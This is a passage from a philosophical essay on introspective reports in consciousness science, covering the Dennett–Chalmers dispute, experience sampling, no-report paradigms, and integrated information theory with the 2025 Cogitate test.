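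*Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception* (Spener 2021) distinguishes the capacity for introspection from the methods that use it. Titchener's method failed when he used it to look for hidden ingredients of experience, but this does not show that people cannot tell whether a light seems to move. Feest cautions that clear instructions, which help people give consistent reports, may also lead them to have or describe the experiences the experimenter expects.

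### Whether the data are reports or experiences

Daniel Dennett thinks scientists can use reports without deciding whether they are true. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) calls this method heterophenomenology, the study of how things seem to someone else. The researcher records what a participant says, interprets it, and lists what she believes about her experience. Dennett counts these beliefs, together with facts about her brain, behaviour and surroundings, as all the data there are. He gives her complete authority over how things seem to her, but none over what is actually happening in her. He jokes that if someone ran into the laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, a strict heterophenomenologist would write down that she believed it was.

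Joseph Levine objected that the data are people's experiences and not merely their judgements about them. Dennett replies with an argument along these lines:

1. If a person has experiences that she does not believe she has, they are as inaccessible to her as they are to the researcher.
2. If she believes that she has experiences that she does not have, it is her belief that needs explaining.
3. So a researcher who treats her beliefs as the data loses nothing usable.

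Chalmers (2004), in *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, argues that a theory could explain how music affects a listener's ear and brain, and why she describes it as she does, yet leave out what it is like to hear it. He counts that experience as data, which each of us has directly in our own case and indirectly, through reports, in other people's. He thinks researchers normally accept a report of an experience unless they have a reason to doubt it, just as they accept a colleague's measurements. This assumes that other people are conscious and mostly report their experiences correctly, which nobody can test directly. But physicists also assume without direct proof that perception tells them about an external world.

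Masked priming, which Dennett discusses, shows how the two descriptions differ. An experimenter flashes a word, covers it almost at once with a blank or patterned rectangle (the mask), and then asks the participant to complete a word beginning with "fri". People shown "scared" are more likely to say "fright", and people shown "cold" are more likely to say "frigid". Yet they sincerely report that they saw only the rectangle before the letters appeared. The mask may prevent the word from becoming conscious, or people may see the word consciously and the mask may make them forget it immediately.

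On Dennett's description, the data are that the participant said "fright" and that she believes she saw no earlier word. He leaves open which explanation is right until there is a theory to decide between them. If, for example, people in every other situation could pick up this kind of information only when they were conscious of it, that would be some reason to think that the participant had seen the word and forgotten it. She would learn this from the theory, not by introspection.

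On Chalmers's account, her report is evidence of a further datum, that there was nothing it was like for her to see the word. A researcher with no reason to distrust her may conclude that she perceived the word unconsciously, and then compare her brain activity with that of people who saw it consciously. The researcher would withdraw the conclusion if there were reason to suspect that she had forgotten the experience.

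Dennett challenged his critics to name an experiment that his method forbids, and Chalmers conceded that both views allow the same experiments. They disagree about what would remain to be explained once a theory had accounted for everything a participant says and does and everything that happens in her brain. Dennett expects that nothing would remain, while Chalmers thinks we would still not know why any of this comes with experience.

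Dennett's caution seems right here, because on either explanation the participant would say that she saw nothing, so her report does not help to choose between them. But his treatment of the case weakens his reply to Levine. If a theory could show that she consciously saw a word that she does not believe she saw, then a theory can tell us about experiences that go beyond people's beliefs. Dennett can answer that such an experience would be a conclusion of the theory and not part of its data. Chalmers would then ask whether "consciously saw" means anything more in the theory than that the brain handled the word in a certain way. Dennett recommends his method partly because it leaves room for illusionism without assuming it.

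### Reports as instrument readings

Goldman, in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, points out that cognitive scientists regularly rely on their participants' introspection, although science is traditionally supposed to use only methods that different investigators can share. Piccinini (2010), in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, thinks the two are compatible. He counts a method as public if different investigators can apply it to the same question and get the same data. Staring at someone's forehead to see their aura fails this test, since most people who try it see no aura. Asking people about their experiences can pass if we think of the participant as a measuring instrument and the scientist as the observer who reads it, because any competent investigator can ask a participant about an experience that only the participant has.

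On this view, a report is evidence about a person's mental state, not just her beliefs, and scientists have to find out how far to trust it. *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* therefore recommends giving up Dennett's neutrality about whether reports are true. In a discussion on The Brains Blog, Piccinini gives an example of how to check reports. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon asked people to say what they were thinking while they solved problems, and their reports fitted both an analysis of the steps the problem required and their eye movements.

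Feest doubts that researchers can check reports of how an experience feels in this way, because nobody has access to the experience except through the person who has it. Reports about problem-solving do differ in this respect, since researchers can work out from the task which steps a solver needs. But the difference does not make checking impossible. The first people to make thermometers had no independent way of knowing the temperature either. They improved their instruments by comparing them with one another and looking for readings that stayed the same when conditions did. Similar comparisons support the reports of people who say they have no mental images, since their pupils do not respond to imagined brightness. Such comparisons cannot show that the reports are about experience rather than the brain processes that accompany it, so they do not help settle the dispute between Dennett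 and Chalmers.

### Sampling experience and interviewing people about it

Russell Hurlburt developed Descriptive Experience Sampling to avoid some of the problems of the old laboratories. A participant carries a beeper that sounds at random moments during an ordinary day. She immediately notes what was in her experience just before the beep, and an investigator interviews her about it within a day or so. She cannot prepare an experience to observe because she cannot predict the beep. She also does not have to generalise about her usual experience, since the question concerns a single moment. The interviewer asks for details and challenges answers that seem to reflect her assumptions about herself.

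Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey used this method with thirty students in a study published in 2008. Five kinds of experience each occurred in roughly a fifth to a third of the samples: inner speech, mental images, feelings, attention to some sensory detail, and unsymbolised thinking, Hurlburt's term for having a definite thought without words or images. Unsymbolised thinking resembles the thoughts that Külpe's observers described. Titchener could have replied that the participants had overlooked faint sensations. Sampling does not rule this out, although it makes it less likely that the experiment itself produced the thoughts.

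To test the method, Hurlburt and Heavey interviewed the same people separately and largely agreed about which kinds of experience had occurred. This shows that the results do not depend heavily on who conducts the interviews, but both investigators use the same categories and could make the same mistakes. In a study published in 2016, Hurlburt and others sampled the experience of five people lying in a brain scanner. Activity in a part of the brain that processes sound rose when inner speech occurred spontaneously, but fell when the experimenters told the same people to speak inwardly. The reports therefore corresponded to a difference in the brain, although the result needs repeating with more participants. The difference also suggests that experiments that ask people to produce experiences on demand may mislead researchers about ordinary ones.

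Piccinini observes that participants in these studies often contradict themselves. He recommends that investigators ask further questions, collect more samples and look for other evidence instead of discarding the reports. Investigators cannot repeat the moment a participant describes, so they can rarely check one person's description of it against anyone else's.

Claire Petitmengin and others use a more intensive method, now often called the micro-phenomenological interview. The interviewer helps a person recall one occasion in detail and asks how things happened, without suggesting answers or asking for reasons. In 2013 Petitmengin and her colleagues tested the method by repeating the experiment with the secretly switched photographs. Participants who had described their choice with the interviewer's help detected the switch 80 per cent of the time, far more often than in the original study.

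The difference is large, but it may not show that the interview gives people better access to their reasons. Spending longer on the choice could simply help them remember the face. To find out whether their descriptions of choosing were accurate, a researcher would need to know what had influenced them, as in the studies that used computer models to infer those influences from a series of choices.

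### Studies that do without reports

Reporting an experience also involves brain activity of its own. People who press a button whenever their experience changes have to notice the change, decide to respond and move a finger. Some of the activity recorded in a study may therefore come from reporting rather than from the experience. To avoid this, researchers look for other signs of what a person is experiencing.

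When each eye receives a different picture, people see the two pictures alternate. This effect, called binocular rivalry, is useful for studying consciousness because the experience changes while the pictures stay the same. Nikos Logothetis trained monkeys to signal which picture they saw, which is still a kind of report. As Chalmers describes the results, activity in the first visual area of the cortex mostly followed what was in front of the monkey's eyes, while activity in a later area closely followed what the monkey signalled seeing.

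In 2014 Stefan Frässle and his colleagues tracked what people were seeing without relying on their reports. They showed each eye a different pattern, so that what the person saw switched between the two. In some trials the patterns drifted in opposite directions, and the eyes reflexively followed whichever one the person was seeing. In others the patterns differed in brightness, and pupil size revealed which one was visible. Brain scans showed that activity in the frontal lobes accompanied the switches when people reported them. When people just watched, frontal activity no longer accompanied the switches, but activity at the back of the brain still did. This counts against theories on which frontal activity makes a picture conscious.

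Studies that track eye movements instead of asking people what they see still depend partly on reports. Researchers trust the eye movements because they match what people say when asked, and assume that the match continues when nobody is asking. The philosopher Ned Block adds that people who just watch may still think about what they see, so not having them press a button to report it does not remove everything that follows experience.

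In 2015, Jan Brascamp and others went further. They studied rivalry between patterns of moving dots so similar that people did not notice the switches from one eye's pattern to the other's, and found very little frontal activity. But if people could not tell that anything had changed, their experience may not have changed. An experiment gives weaker evidence about experience the more completely it removes reporting and noticing.

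### A theory that begins with experience

Most researchers start with the brain and look for whatever accompanies consciousness. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which Christof Koch applied to split-brain patients, starts with what Tononi takes to be undeniable about experience. The initial axiom of the 2023 version is that experience exists. The five others are that every experience exists for its subject, is specific, is unified, has definite borders and has a structure. Ruth's experience of the train and the screech is unified in Tononi's sense because it is not just two separate experiences. It has definite borders because everything is either part of it, like the screech, or not, like her blood pressure.

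Supporters of the theory then look for a physical property to match each of these features. For unity, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Every experience is unified, so it does not consist of independent experiences.
2. Whatever physical system underlies an experience must account for this.
3. A system accounts for it if its parts affect one another so much that dividing them would change what the system can do.
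4. So an experience depends on a system that cannot be divided without such a loss.

The quantity phi measures how much dividing a system changes its causal powers. To calculate it, one compares every way of dividing the system and measures the change from the division that makes the least difference. Two unconnected computers have a phi of zero as a pair, because separating them changes nothing.

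The rule that Koch relied on, that only the system with the highest phi is conscious when systems overlap, comes from the axiom of definite borders. Suppose groups of neurons A and B together have a phi of 4, B and C together have a phi of 3, and no other system that overlaps them has a phi above 2. Then A and B are conscious together, and B and C are not. If damage between A and B reduced their phi to 2.5, B and C would become conscious together, although nothing inside that pair had changed.

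*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) uses this theory to argue tentatively that companies and states have no experience, even though they have aims and act on them. A company overlaps with its members' brains, which are presumably far more integrated, so under this rule the company would not be conscious. In contrast, Schwitzgebel had argued that materialists should think the United States is probably conscious. The rule also excludes the overlapping subjects that Roelofs defends.

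In 2018, Tim Bayne argued that several axioms of integrated information theory are not self-evident, and that the self-evident ones do little to constrain a theory of consciousness. Bayne defends the unity thesis with arguments rather than treating it as self-evident, and philosophers who deny it do not seem to be contradicting something obvious. He would prefer scientists to treat consciousness as they treat other natural kinds, by studying clear cases and revising their description as they learn more.

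Someone who accepts the axioms can still question the step from them to physical systems. Kant pointed out that the idea "I" may be simple while the thing it stands for is not. Similarly, an experience could be unified although the process behind it is less integrated than phi requires. Tononi can reasonably answer that a matching physical property best explains unity, but then the claim about the brain is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

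The rule against overlap is harder to derive. Ruth's experience may have definite contents even if another subject shares some of them, just as two clubs can have exact membership lists and some members in common. She cannot learn by introspection whether anyone else shares her ache. Tononi's supporters also argue that the same causes should not be counted twice, but nobody learns this principle about causes by examining an experience.

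### The 2025 test

In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a test of integrated information theory against global workspace theory in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for half a second, one second or a second and a half. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head, and electrodes implanted inside patients' skulls for medical reasons. Participants pressed a button only when they saw certain targets, so the researchers could also study brain responses to pictures that people saw clearly but did not have to report.

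Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would carry information about a picture, and stay synchronised with one another, for as long as the picture was visible. Supporters of global workspace theory predicted that the front of the brain would also carry the information, with a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.

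Both theories did badly on some predictions. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did, but the researchers did not find the predicted sustained synchronisation there. The front of the brain carried information about what kind of thing people saw, but little about some other details, such as which way a face was turned. It also generally showed no burst of activity when the picture disappeared.

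The experiment did not test the axioms. Everyone in it could see the pictures, and supporters of global workspace theory can agree that the resulting experiences were unified and definite. Nor did the researchers calculate phi, which is impractical for anything as large as a brain. The predictions about the back of the brain came from an additional claim, that the way neurons there are connected should produce a high phi. If that claim is false, integrated information theory could still be true despite the missing synchronisation. Finding the synchronisation would also not have been evidence that two conscious systems cannot overlap.
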